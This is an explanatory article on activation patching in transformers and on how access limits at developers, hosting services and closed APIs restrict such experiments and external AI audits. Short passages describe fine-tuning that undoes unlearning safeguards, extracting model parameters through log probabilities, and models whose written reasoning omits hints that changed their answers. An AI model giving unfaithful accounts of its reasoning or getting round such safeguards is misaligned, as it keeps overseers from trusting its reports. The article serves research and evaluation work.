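# Access limits on activation patching and the causal claims it can support

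## What is activation patching, and which parts of a transformer can be changed?

Activation patching is a technique for finding which internal parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. A researcher runs the network on one input, replaces one of its internal states with the value that state takes on another input, and measures how the output changes. The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms a person can follow. Researchers apply it mostly to transformers, the architecture behind most large language models. They also call it causal tracing, interchange intervention or resample ablation, though these terms differ slightly in meaning.

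*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) calls the component whose output the investigator replaces a *site*, and the output quantity the investigator records a *readout*. To specify a site fully, one must give the component, its layer and the token position.

### From tokens to logits

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this computation for the decoder-only transformer, the design of the GPT models. The model first looks up each token's vector, a row of numbers in an embedding matrix. GPT-2 adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text. The model then carries one vector per token position through all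 its layers. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream.

Layers add to the residual stream and do not overwrite it. If $x_i^{l}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, then

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l}$$

where $a_i^{l}$ comes from the layer's attention block and $m_i^{l}$ from its MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron).

The attention block moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that work in parallel. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model used in much of this literature, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in all. At position $i$, a head computes a query vector from the residual stream there, and a key vector from every position up to and including $i$. It multiplies the query with each key and applies a softmax function, which turns the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to one. These weights are the attention pattern,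 and they determine how much the head reads from each position. The head then uses them to average the value vectors from those positions, which carry the information it moves, and adds a transformed version of the average to the residual stream at $i$. Because heads read only from the current and earlier positions, information about a later word cannot reach an earlier one.

The MLP block works on one position at a time. It multiplies that position's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the results by a second matrix. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the neurons.

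After the last layer, the model rescales the residual stream at the final position and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix. This produces one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Because the residual stream is a sum, the logits are also a sum (apart from the final rescaling) of one contribution from each head, each MLP block and the original embedding. This additivity is a large part of why so many experiments measure a logit difference. The difference between two logits is also the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so a logit difference of 3 means the first token is about 20 times as probable as the second.

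### Where an investigator can intervene

Nearly every quantity in that computation can serve as a site, provided one has the access to change it.

| Site | What the investigator replaces | What still follows the current prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream at a layer and position | The whole vector, with everything that earlier layers added there | All other positions at that layer |
| Head output | The vector one head adds | Other heads, MLP blocks, and the stream that runs past the head |
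| Attention pattern | The weights with which a head reads from each position | The values that the head reads |
| MLP output | The vector an MLP block adds | The attention output and the stream that runs past the block |
| Neuron | One number inside an MLP block | The other neurons of the block |
| Direction in a vector | The vector's component along one chosen direction | The rest of the vector |
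| Output logits | The final scores | All internal states |

Two rows need a comment. To patch a direction, the investigator picks a vector $u$ of length one, removes the current state's component along $u$, and puts in the component from the other run:

$$\tilde{h} = h - (h \cdot u)\,u + (h' \cdot u)\,u$$

Suppose the current state is $h = (2, 5)$, the state from the other run is $h' = (7, 1)$, and $u = (1, 0)$. Replacing only the component along $u$ gives the patched state $(7, 5)$. Models may well encode a feature along a direction that matches no single neuron, and patching along a direction is suited to that case. The logits are an unusual site to patch because nothing in the same pass is downstream of them. Editing a logit can change which token the model emits, but it reveals nothing about how the model computed its scores.

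Finer sites allow more specific hypotheses, but there are many more to search. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) treats this as the main trade-off in choosing what to intervene on. For a 15-token prompt, GPT-2 small has 180 layer-position combinations for the residual stream, 2,160 head outputs and more than half a million neuron values. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise starting coarsely with the residual stream, then moving to finer sites. Their last step is path patching, in which the replaced value reaches only one chosen downstream component, while an ordinary patch affects everything that comes later. Path patching can distinguish a head that acts on the output directly from one that acts through a second head.

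### One experiment, three runs

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the procedure with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in", which should lead to "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which should lead to "Rome". A natural readout is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The readout values below are invented.

1. Clean run. The investigator runs the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt, stores the internal states and records the readout, say 3.0.
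2. Corrupted run. The investigator runs the model on the Colosseum prompt. The readout is −1.0, so the model now favours "Rome".
3. Patched run. The investigator runs the Colosseum prompt again but overwrites one state, for instance the output of a middle-layer MLP block at the last token of the landmark's name, with the value from the clean run. Everything downstream recomputes from the altered state. The readout is 2.0.

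The positions must line up for the overwriting to make sense, so Zhang and Nanda choose replacement words with the same number of tokens as the originals.

To compare sites and prompts, researchers put the result on a common scale:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{2.0 - (-1.0)}{3.0 - (-1.0)} = \frac{3.0}{4.0} = 0.75$$

A score of 0 means the patch didn't change the readout, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean value. Here the score of 0.75 means the patch closed three quarters of the gap between the corrupted and clean readouts. Scores at different sites can add up to more than 1, so 0.75 is not that site's share of the computation. If an early block derives the city and a later block passes it on, restoring either one can restore the answer, and both score close to 1. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification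 circuit in Mamba* (2024) points out that the score also isn't bounded by 0 and 1. In the example, a patched readout of 3.4 would score 1.1, and one of −1.8 would score −0.2. When the clean and corrupted readouts are almost equal, the denominator is close to zero and we can learn very little from the score.

The same scale works with other readouts. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the probability of the correct answer and multiplies by 100. That procedure goes back to Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They needed only one prompt per fact because they corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name. In GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 factual statements. Restoring a single state vector,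 in layer 15 at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half the loss.

### Noising, denoising, ablation and the effects they measure

The Eiffel Tower example uses denoising, in which the investigator puts a clean state into the corrupted run. In noising, the investigator puts a corrupted state into the clean run. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) describes noising as the current default for measuring a component's importance.

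Ablation removes a component's information by replacing its output with something uninformative. Zero ablation replaces the output with zero, and mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over a set of prompts. The replacement can also be random noise or the component's output on another prompt. In the last case, ablation is the same operation as noising.

The terms used to describe patching results come from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) brought to language models. The paper borrows an example from Judea Pearl, in which a drug acts on a disease but also gives some patients a headache. Those patients take aspirin, which also acts on the disease. Aspirin is therefore a mediator, an intermediate variable through which part of the drug's effect passes. Vig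 and colleagues treat changes to the prompt as the drug, and neurons and attention heads as the mediators. In one example, GPT-2 continues "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of "he" to "she" of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raises the ratio to 13.1. They then asked how much of that change passes through a given component.

Write $Y(x, M(x'))$ for the readout when the model receives prompt $x$ while site $M$ holds the value it has on prompt $x'$, and $Y(x)$ for an ordinary run. Suppose that a noising run at the site in the Eiffel Tower example gives 1.5. The effects are then:

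- The total effect is the whole difference that the prompt makes: $Y(\text{clean}) - Y(\text{corrupted}) = 3.0 - (-1.0) = 4.0$.
- The indirect effect is the part that passes through the site. Denoising estimates it as $Y(\text{corrupted}, M(\text{clean})) - Y(\text{corrupted}) = 3.0$, noising as $Y(\text{clean}) - Y(\text{clean}, M(\text{corrupted})) = 1.5$.
- The direct effect is what remains when the prompt changes but the site does not: $Y(\text{clean}, M(\text{corrupted})) - Y(\text{corrupted}) = 2.5$.

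Direct here means "not through this site". It may still run through dozens of other components.

The two estimates of the indirect effect differ by a factor of two, but both are correct. The site's influence depends on what the rest of the model is doing, and the rest of the model runs on a different prompt in each case. The noising estimate plus the direct effect always gives the total (1.5 + 2.5 = 4.0), whereas the denoising estimate plus the direct effect gives 5.5 in this example. The total minus this second sum is −1.5, which is an interaction effect. Papers also use different names for these quantities. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the noising quantity the "natural indirect effect", but Pearl's original definition gives that name to the denoising quantity, which Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the "pure indirect effect". Meng and colleagues' "indirect effect" is also a denoising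 quantity.

In a second line of work, *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) introduced the interchange intervention to test whether a network implements a particular algorithm. The investigator takes the vector that the network creates at some location on one input, puts it in the same location on another input, and checks whether the output is the one the algorithm predicts. The operation is a patch, but the investigator has to commit to a predicted output in advance, which makes the test much more demanding than checking whether the readout changed.

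### The indirect object task and its heads

Much of the debate about what patching shows concerns one small circuit. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes a sentence that names two people and is missing its last word. In their example, Mary and John have gone to a shop, and the text ends with "John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is the indirect object, "Mary", rather than the subject, "John". They called the task indirect object identification (IOI), and their main measure was the logit of the indirect object minus the logit of the subject. Across 100,000 such sentences, this difference averaged 3.56, and the indirect object had the higher logit in 99.3% of cases.

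The task suits this kind of work because the answer is a single token and the sentences come from templates whose parts can be varied separately. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) lists these among its reasons for reusing the task. It reports 79.7% accuracy for GPT-2 small, presumably because it uses a stricter measure than a preference between two names.

A person could solve the task in three steps: find the names, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues propose that groups of attention heads carry out something close to this:

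- Duplicate Token Heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before, including where.
- S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) act at the last token, "to". They attend to the second "John", pick up that signal, and write information that changes the queries of the Name Mover Heads, so that those attend less to "John".
- Name Mover Heads also act at the last token. They copy whichever name they attend to into the output, and with "John" suppressed that name is "Mary".
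- Backup Name Mover Heads do not normally move the name to the output. They take over the job when someone removes the Name Mover Heads.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. The other classes are Previous Token Heads and Induction Heads, which help detect the repeated name, and Negative Name Mover Heads, which make the right answer less likely.

The evidence for these labels is uneven, but it is good for the three Name Mover Heads. Path patching showed that they act directly on the logits, and their average attention to the indirect object was 0.59. When Wang and colleagues passed a name's vector through each head's output weights, the same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the Duplicate Token Heads, they list checks that they didn't have time to do. They also intervened only on heads, so their account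 omits whatever the MLP blocks after the first contribute, although removing all of those blocks destroys the model's ability to do the task. The circuit has still become a standard test case, and Kadu and colleagues were running new experiments on it in 2026.

### Carrying, needing, sufficing and computing

When a patch changes the readout, one may want to conclude that the site carries some piece of information, that the behaviour needs the site, that the site is sufficient for the behaviour, or that the site computes a variable one can name. These claims are easy to confuse, but they need different tests.

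Carrying information is the weakest of them. The usual test is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from the model's internal states. Geiger, Richardson and Potts studied a version of the language model BERT that predicts whether one sentence follows from another, where the two sentences differ in a single word (as in "dogs" and "pugs"). They probed 36 locations for the relation between the two words and could predict it from 34 of them. A probe cannot show whether the model uses the relation at any of those 34 locations. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this limit with a small network built so that a probe finds information that does not affect the output.

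Testing whether a behaviour needs a site requires noising or ablation, which damages the site while the model otherwise runs on the clean prompt. If the behaviour breaks, the site was necessary in that setting. An intact behaviour doesn't show that the site was unused, because another component may have taken over its role. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, which led them to discover the backup heads.

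Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour when the corrupted run supplies everything else. In a toy example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps: a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the combination. The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Restoring the neuron alone brings "Prize" back, but restoring the head alone does not, because the neuron still lacks "Peace". Noising the head breaks the behaviour, so the head is necessary but not sufficient. When two components can each produce the behaviour alone, denoising finds both, while noising either one changes nothing. In both directions, patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. If the prompts differ only in naming the Colosseum or the Louvre, patching can't locate the components that both prompts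 use to recognise that the sentence is in English.

A claim that a site computes a named variable needs a prediction that an interchange intervention can test. Geiger, Lu and colleagues use the example of a network that adds three numbers, with the hypothesis that some site holds the sum of the first two. The network is run on (1, 2, 3), with that site's state patched in from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the output must be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the site held only the first number, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if it held the complete sum, the output would be 15. All three hypotheses predict a change from the original output of 6, so only the exact value can distinguish them. If the second run had been on (4, 2, 6), the first two hypotheses would both have predicted 9, so the definition requires the prediction to hold for every pair of inputs.

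Real networks rarely come close to that standard. At the most promising of the 36 locations in BERT, Geiger, Richardson and Potts ran about 7 million interchange interventions, one for every pair of examples in a set of 2,678. They then searched for subsets within which every intervention gave the output that the algorithm predicted. The largest they found had 98 examples. Chance can't plausibly explain a subset that large, since if the interventions had random effects, the expected number of such subsets with even 20 examples would be less than one hundred-millionth. But 98 examples are under 4% of the set. Their search could have missed larger subsets, and they concluded only that the model "at least partially" embeds the algorithm.

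## Who can intervene on which models, and through what tools?

Researchers could run the experiments on GPT-2 and BERT because anyone can download those models. GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters, which take up half a gigabyte, so a laptop is enough to read and overwrite every state in it. The strongest models of late 2026 are closed. Their developers keep the weights on company servers and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which mostly takes in text and returns text. API customers cannot save or overwrite internal states, so they cannot do activation patching.

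Some arrangements fall in between. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish black-box access (prompts and outputs only), grey-box access (some internal information) and white-box access (all internal states, plus the ability to change them). They build on this distinction to define three access levels, AL1 to AL3, for evaluators, the outside specialists who test a model for dangerous capabilities. In practice, evaluators often get only black-box access. The evaluator rows in the table show what each level would include. A gradient, in the third column, measures how much an output would change if one weight or state changed very slightly.

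| Who | Weights | Gradients | States by layer and token position | Log probabilities | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer staff | Read and change | Read and change | Read and change | Read and change | Read and change, with full reasoning |
| Anyone running open weights locally | Read and change | Read and change | Read and change | Read and change | Read and change, with full reasoning |
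| Users of open models hosted by NDIF | Public, but the hosted copy stays fixed | Read and change within a request | Read and change within a request | Read and change within a request | Read and change |
| Evaluator at AL3 (white-box) | Change by fine-tuning, with a training objective of their own | Read and change | Read and change | Read and change | Read and change, with full reasoning |
| Evaluator at AL2 (grey-box) | Change by fine-tuning on their own data | No | Read some | Read | Read and change, with full reasoning |
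| Evaluator at AL1 (black-box) | No | No | No | No | Write prompts, read outputs and sometimes full reasoning |
| Ordinary API customer | No (some models allow fine-tuning) | No | No | Read, on some models | Write prompts, read answers, with limits on editing earlier turns |

Only the first four rows allow activation patching. An AL2 evaluator can train a probe on the states they see, but can't overwrite those states to test whether the model uses them.

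Developer staff can patch closed models, and some publish what they find. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments run inside Anthropic on its Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". When the researchers replaced the internal features for Texas with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". This is the same kind of experiment as patching along a direction. Anthropic has since helped release tools for running such experiments on small open models, but nobody outside the company can repeat this one on Haiku.

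### Why open weights are not full access in practice

Size is the obvious obstacle to intervening on a large model. Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, has about a trillion parameters, which occupy 500 gigabytes at four bits each. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre GPU, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so an investigator needs at least seven of them just to hold the parameters, and activations need additional memory. The model uses only about 32 billion parameters for any one token, but it uses different ones for different tokens, so all of them have to stay loaded.

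When a model spans several GPUs, its internal states are spread across them. Under tensor parallelism, a common way to split a model, each GPU holds some of the heads and neurons in every layer. It computes its share of what a block adds to the residual stream, and the GPUs then sum their shares. If one GPU computes (1, 2) and another computes (3, −1), the block's true output is (4, 1). An investigator who reads the first GPU before the summation gets (1, 2), which is not the output of any complete component. To set the block's output to (0, 5), the investigator has to overwrite the sum on every GPU. If they write (0, 5) to both GPUs before the summation, the model receives (0, 10). Neither mistake crashes the program, so the investigator can easily take the outcome for a valid result.

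Storage also grows quickly. Kimi K2 has 61 layers and a residual stream 7,168 numbers wide. At two bytes per number, storing the residual stream after every layer takes about 0.9 megabytes per token, or a manageable 9 gigabytes or so for a text of 10,000 tokens. The attention patterns are impractical to store because every head has a weight for each pair of positions. The model has 64 heads per layer, 3,904 in all, and their patterns over 10,000 tokens would fill about 780 gigabytes, more than the model.

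Modern software avoids this cost by never storing the patterns. Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known method in *FlashAttention*. If $s_j$ is a head's score for position $j$ and $v_j$ the value vector there, the head needs

$$\frac{\sum_j e^{s_j} v_j}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

A program can build up both sums one block of positions at a time, rescaling as it goes to keep the numbers from overflowing, and divide at the end. It discards each block's scores after adding them in. A routine like this is called a fused kernel because it does several steps in one GPU operation. The complete attention pattern never exists in the GPU's main memory, so researchers can't read or replace it there.

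Fused attention kernels don't store the attention pattern, so an investigator who wants to patch it has to switch to a slower implementation that does. Many experiments don't require this, because the fused kernel still returns each head's weighted average of values. The model computes the head's output from that average, so patching the average works as well as patching the output. The switch matters for hypotheses about where a head attends, such as the claim that Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small attend to the indirect object.

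The programs that run large models quickly are a further difficulty. In PyTorch, the library in which most researchers work, one can attach a hook to a component, a function that runs whenever the component produces an output and may return a different one. Serving engines such as vLLM, which companies use to answer many requests at once, gain much of their speed by skipping the steps at which a hook would run:

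- They record a sequence of GPU operations once and then replay it. A replay bypasses the Python code, so an ordinary hook doesn't fire.
- They pack tokens from unrelated requests into one array. The 15th row of that array may be the third token of somebody else's prompt, and a patch addressed to "position 15" would land there.
- They keep the keys and values of earlier prompts and reuse them when a new prompt starts with the same words. A hook sees no states for the reused positions. Worse, if the engine keeps keys and values from a patched run, a later clean run may pick them up.

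Investigators can switch these features off, but this makes the model run more slowly. They can also use software that adapts to these features. The vllm-lens library gives access to internal states in vLLM, and the NNsight library can run models through vLLM.

### Running interventions on somebody else's machine

The main alternative for researchers without a GPU cluster is to send the intervention to a machine that already has the model loaded. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system. NNsight is a Python library for reading and changing the states of PyTorch models. NDIF, the National Deep Inference Fabric, hosts open-weight models for researchers and is funded by the US National Science Foundation.

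With NNsight, the user writes the intervention as a short piece of code that names a component and says what to do with its output. The library can run this code on a local model or send it to NDIF. NDIF's server runs the model, carries out each instruction when the computation reaches the named component, and returns only the values the user asked to keep. For the Eiffel Tower experiment, a researcher would have the server run the clean prompt and save one MLP output, run the corrupted prompt with that output patched in, and return only the logits of "Paris" and "Rome", while the activations stay on the server.

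Many researchers can share one copy of a model this way, so they don't each have to load it themselves. Because the copy is shared, nobody can permanently change its weights, and users are limited to the models NDIF hosts and may have to wait in a queue. All of those models have open weights, but a company could offer the same service for a closed model without releasing its weights.

### What the closed APIs let a customer do

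The large companies' APIs offer no such access, and they became more restrictive in 2026. The closest thing to an internal readout that an API can return is the log probability of each token. OpenAI's *Changelog* announced on 3 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra does not support log probabilities. Customers also can't adjust Astra's temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. OpenAI's reference page for the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, also rules out fine-tuning.

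Customers can apparently still get log probabilities from GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but only when the model answers without reasoning first. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the request for log probabilities whenever reasoning effort is set to anything other than "none", a setting that Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have. OpenAI's changelog entry for the 17 November release of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol doesn't specify whether either model returns log probabilities.

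Google gave its customers log probabilities, then removed them from newer models. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, presented them as a new feature of Gemini on the company's cloud platform, writing that "The model's reasoning is no longer a black box." J_Kvt, a user of Google's developer forum, later found that Gemini 2.5 Flash returned log probabilities but Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*). The reply on the forum was that this was intended and that the 3.X models no longer return them. The person replying gave neither a name nor a reason, so this is thin evidence of the company's policy, and it doesn't settle whether Gemini 4 returns them.

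Anthropic's restrictions concern the text of the conversation. Claude reasons before it answers, and the API returns this reasoning as an encrypted "thinking block", which the customer sends back with the next message so that the model can continue from it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the API now rejects a request if the customer has changed the instructions, tools or messages before a thinking block since the model produced it. This rule applies to everyone using Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026 using Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

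Customers may still edit the earlier text if they let the API remove the affected thinking blocks. The model then answers without its earlier reasoning, so researchers can't change the conversation while holding the reasoning fixed. OpenAI seems to have done the same with GPT-6.2. Its changelog mentions a change in how the API preserves reasoning after such edits, and the developer O’Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that the API drops all reasoning that follows an edited message.

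Other limits make it harder to repeat another person's experiment. On four of the newest Claude models, Anthropic lets only the account that created a thinking block, or a linked account, reuse it, so a second laboratory can't resume a conversation from the first laboratory's transcript with the reasoning intact. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* says customers can no longer turn off that model's reasoning. According to the *Claude Platform release notes*, Anthropic also scheduled Claude Sonnet 4.5 for retirement on 30 November 2026, after which API customers can't rerun old experiments on it.

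Customers could once write the first words of Claude's reply and have the model continue. Anthropic reportedly stopped accepting this with its 4.6 models. According to Anthropic's release notes of 7 October, requests that do this can fail on Claude Haiku 5.5, as can requests that set the temperature.

Both companies say they protect the reasoning to prevent distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic argues that a model trained this way can pick up dangerous capabilities without the safeguards. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an organised attempt, begun in early July 2026, to extract protected reasoning, and its *Combatting adversarial distillation* treats the practice as a safety problem. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic gives an early estimate that its new methods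 cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90 to 99%.

The same motive probably explains the missing log probabilities, since a full set of probabilities is better training material than a single sampled word. But OpenAI gives no reason in its changelog or migration guide, and the reply on Google's forum didn't include one either.

These measures also hinder people who have no interest in copying a model. Anthropic concedes that editing earlier context "has legitimate applications". O’Shei objects that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need to see them, because the reasoning is often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong.

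Anthropic and OpenAI both give approved customers access to models that will do more, but not to those models' internal states. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it has verified, and OpenAI requires separate approval for models trained for security research and for biology.

### Access levels for evaluators

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) asked what kinds of access outside researchers need, from sampling and fine-tuning to inspecting and modifying a model's internals. They proposed that developers provide special research APIs that would let researchers do more than customers can, without giving them the weights. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) used the division into black-box, grey-box and white-box access and added "outside-the-box"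 access, meaning access to documents, training data, code and the developer's own test results.

Charnock and colleagues turn these ideas into levels that a contract or a regulator could refer to. Each level combines a depth of access to the model with an amount of information about it:

- AL1 is black-box access with minimal information. It can include a version of the model without safety training, early versions from the training process, and the unedited reasoning. They suggest it for minor updates and models that pose little risk.
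- AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information. The evaluator can see log probabilities, logits and some activations, choose how the model samples its tokens, and fine-tune the model on any data. They suggest it for releases with a large jump in capabilities.
- AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. The evaluator can view and change internal states and gradients. They suggest it for step changes in capability, or where a decision to release the model depends on the result.

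Charnock and colleagues drew up the levels because of a gap in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from 2025 that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. The code requires signatories to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, which may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes, but it doesn't define any of these. The researchers match them to AL1, AL2 and AL3, respectively. This is their own interpretation, and they expect it to change over time.

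Charnock and colleagues classify observing neuron activations as grey-box access (AL2) and changing them as white-box access. If regulators adopted their proposal, a developer could meet the "state of the art" standard without allowing any activation patching. The ranking makes sense as a measure of how much an evaluator can do, but it is less convincing as a measure of how much a developer reveals, at least for patching. An AL2 evaluator may download activations in bulk and retrain the model on any data. A patching service like NDIF's could reveal much less by keeping every activation on the developer's server and returning one logit difference per experiment.

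### The dispute over deeper access

Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor who can only send prompts and read outputs can find failures but can't rule them out, because nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of possible prompts. Such an auditor also can't examine parts of the system separately or find out why a failure occurred. White-box access allows stronger attacks, fine-tuning that brings out hidden abilities, and interpretability methods such as activation patching.

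Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) provide good evidence for the value of deeper access in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They tested methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, and found that fine-tuning could undo the best of these methods within 16 steps. An evaluator with only prompts could have mistaken such a model for safe. However, the experiment supports access to fine-tuning, which AL2 already includes, and provides no comparable measure of what an evaluator gains from patching. The three papers that make the case here are also not independent, because Stephen Casper is an author of all of them, including the one that proposes the access levels.

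Developers have reasons to limit access, since even log probabilities can reveal how a company built its model. The unembedding matrix is fixed, so the logits can vary in only as many independent directions as the final state vector has entries, however many prompts one tries. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this to recover the matrix for two small OpenAI models, and with it the width of the residual stream, for less than 20 dollars. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. Charnock and colleagues cite this result as a risk of grey-box access, and think the risk is greater with activations and gradients, because an attacker might reconstruct more of the model from them.

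They also warn that an evaluator could leak a successful method for getting around the safeguards, or use a model without safety training to plan a cyberattack. An evaluator who works for several companies could unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. Guarding against these risks takes staff time, and a developer may not have people who know how to do it.

Most of the proposed safeguards come from other industries that let outsiders inspect sensitive material. Evaluators would sign non-disclosure agreements and get accounts that expire automatically and give access only to what their task requires. Servers would log every file the evaluators opened and every operation they ran. For the most sensitive material, evaluators would work under escort in a room on the company's premises, without a wireless connection. The developer could also offer white-box tools through an API, so that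 the weights never leave its servers.

Charnock and colleagues conclude that companies can "likely" mitigate the risks. That seems fair for access controls and supervised rooms, given how routinely banks and drug manufacturers submit to inspection. It is less convincing for newer techniques such as secure enclaves, sealed computing environments meant to let an evaluator test a model without seeing it. Charnock and colleagues concede that these are still inefficient for large computations and require all parties to be online at the same time. Their argument also rests on analogy, because they report no trial in which a developer gave evaluators white-box access under such safeguards and checked what leaked.

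Time may limit evaluators as much as access does. The Code of Practice considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that external evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4, and that the UK AI Security Institute and the evaluation company Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With three weeks or less, they write, evaluators can usually run existing tests but have no time to design new ones or repeat those that fail. Such a deadline would hinder patching more than most methods, because before the first useful run evaluators have to get hooks working on an unfamiliar architecture, check that a patch lands at the intended layer and token position, and build pairs of prompts on which the model behaves as expected.

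## What can be tested with only prompts and outputs?

An investigator who can only exchange text with a model can still run a controlled experiment. If the investigator changes "Eiffel Tower" to "Colosseum" and nothing else, only that change can explain a systematic difference between the answers, because the investigator chose the prompts and so no hidden factor influenced both the prompt and the answer. In patching notation, the experiment identifies the total effect, $Y(\text{clean}) - Y(\text{corrupted})$. If the model samples its answers, $Y$ is the probability of a particular answer, which the investigator estimates from repeated runs.

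The total effect doesn't show how the model got from the prompt to the answer. In the earlier example of adding three numbers, one network could add the first two numbers and then the third, while another adds the last two and then the first. If both add correctly, they give the same output on every input, so no set of prompts can tell them apart. An interchange intervention can distinguish them if just one of the networks has a site that holds the sum of the first two numbers.

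Prompts can still rule out some mechanisms. For example, if GPT-2 small solved the IOI task by repeating the first name it read, it would answer wrongly when the sentence opens with "John and Mary" and John then gives away the drink. A few prompts are enough to refute that hypothesis, but many others survive. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that even with full access to a network, several circuits can reproduce its behaviour and several algorithms can match its internal states. However, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits made of different components can implement the same computation, so counting circuits overstates the number of distinct mechanisms. Without internal access, an investigator can't check whether two surviving candidates implement the same computation.

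### Written reasoning as a mediator

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the reasoning is an intermediate step that an outsider may be able to work with. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes a two-stage process in which the model samples a reasoning text given the prompt, then an answer given both the prompt and the reasoning. A change to the prompt can therefore affect the answer directly or through the reasoning, which acts as a mediator.

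Suppose the change is a hint saying that a professor thinks the answer is B. The table gives invented probabilities that the model answers B.

| | Reasoning written without the hint | Reasoning written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the hint | 20% | 45% |
| Prompt with the hint | 30% | 60% |

The total effect is 60 − 20 = 40 points. The direct effect, from changing the prompt while keeping the original reasoning, is 30 − 20 = 10 points. The indirect effect is 45 − 20 = 25 points, and the remaining 5 points are an interaction effect. Because the model's reasoning varies from run to run, each cell is an average over many reasoning texts.

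Ordinary use of a model yields only two of the four cells, the 20% and the 60%. The other two pair a prompt with reasoning that the model wrote for a different prompt. With open weights, the investigator can place that reasoning after the new prompt and let the model continue. The newest closed models don't allow this, because their APIs reject the edited conversation or drop the reasoning. Pasting the old reasoning into the user's message doesn't help, since it becomes part of the prompt and the model then writes new reasoning. The investigator therefore learns that the hint moved the answer by 40 points, but not how much of that shift came through the reasoning.

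Reading the reasoning is a poor substitute for this experiment. Under a common test, reasoning counts as unfaithful if a hint changed the answer and the reasoning never mentions the hint. Zaman and Srivastava applied this test to three small open models, and at least 80% of the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer counted as unfaithful. But using mediation analysis, they found that unmentioned hints can still affect the answer through the reasoning.

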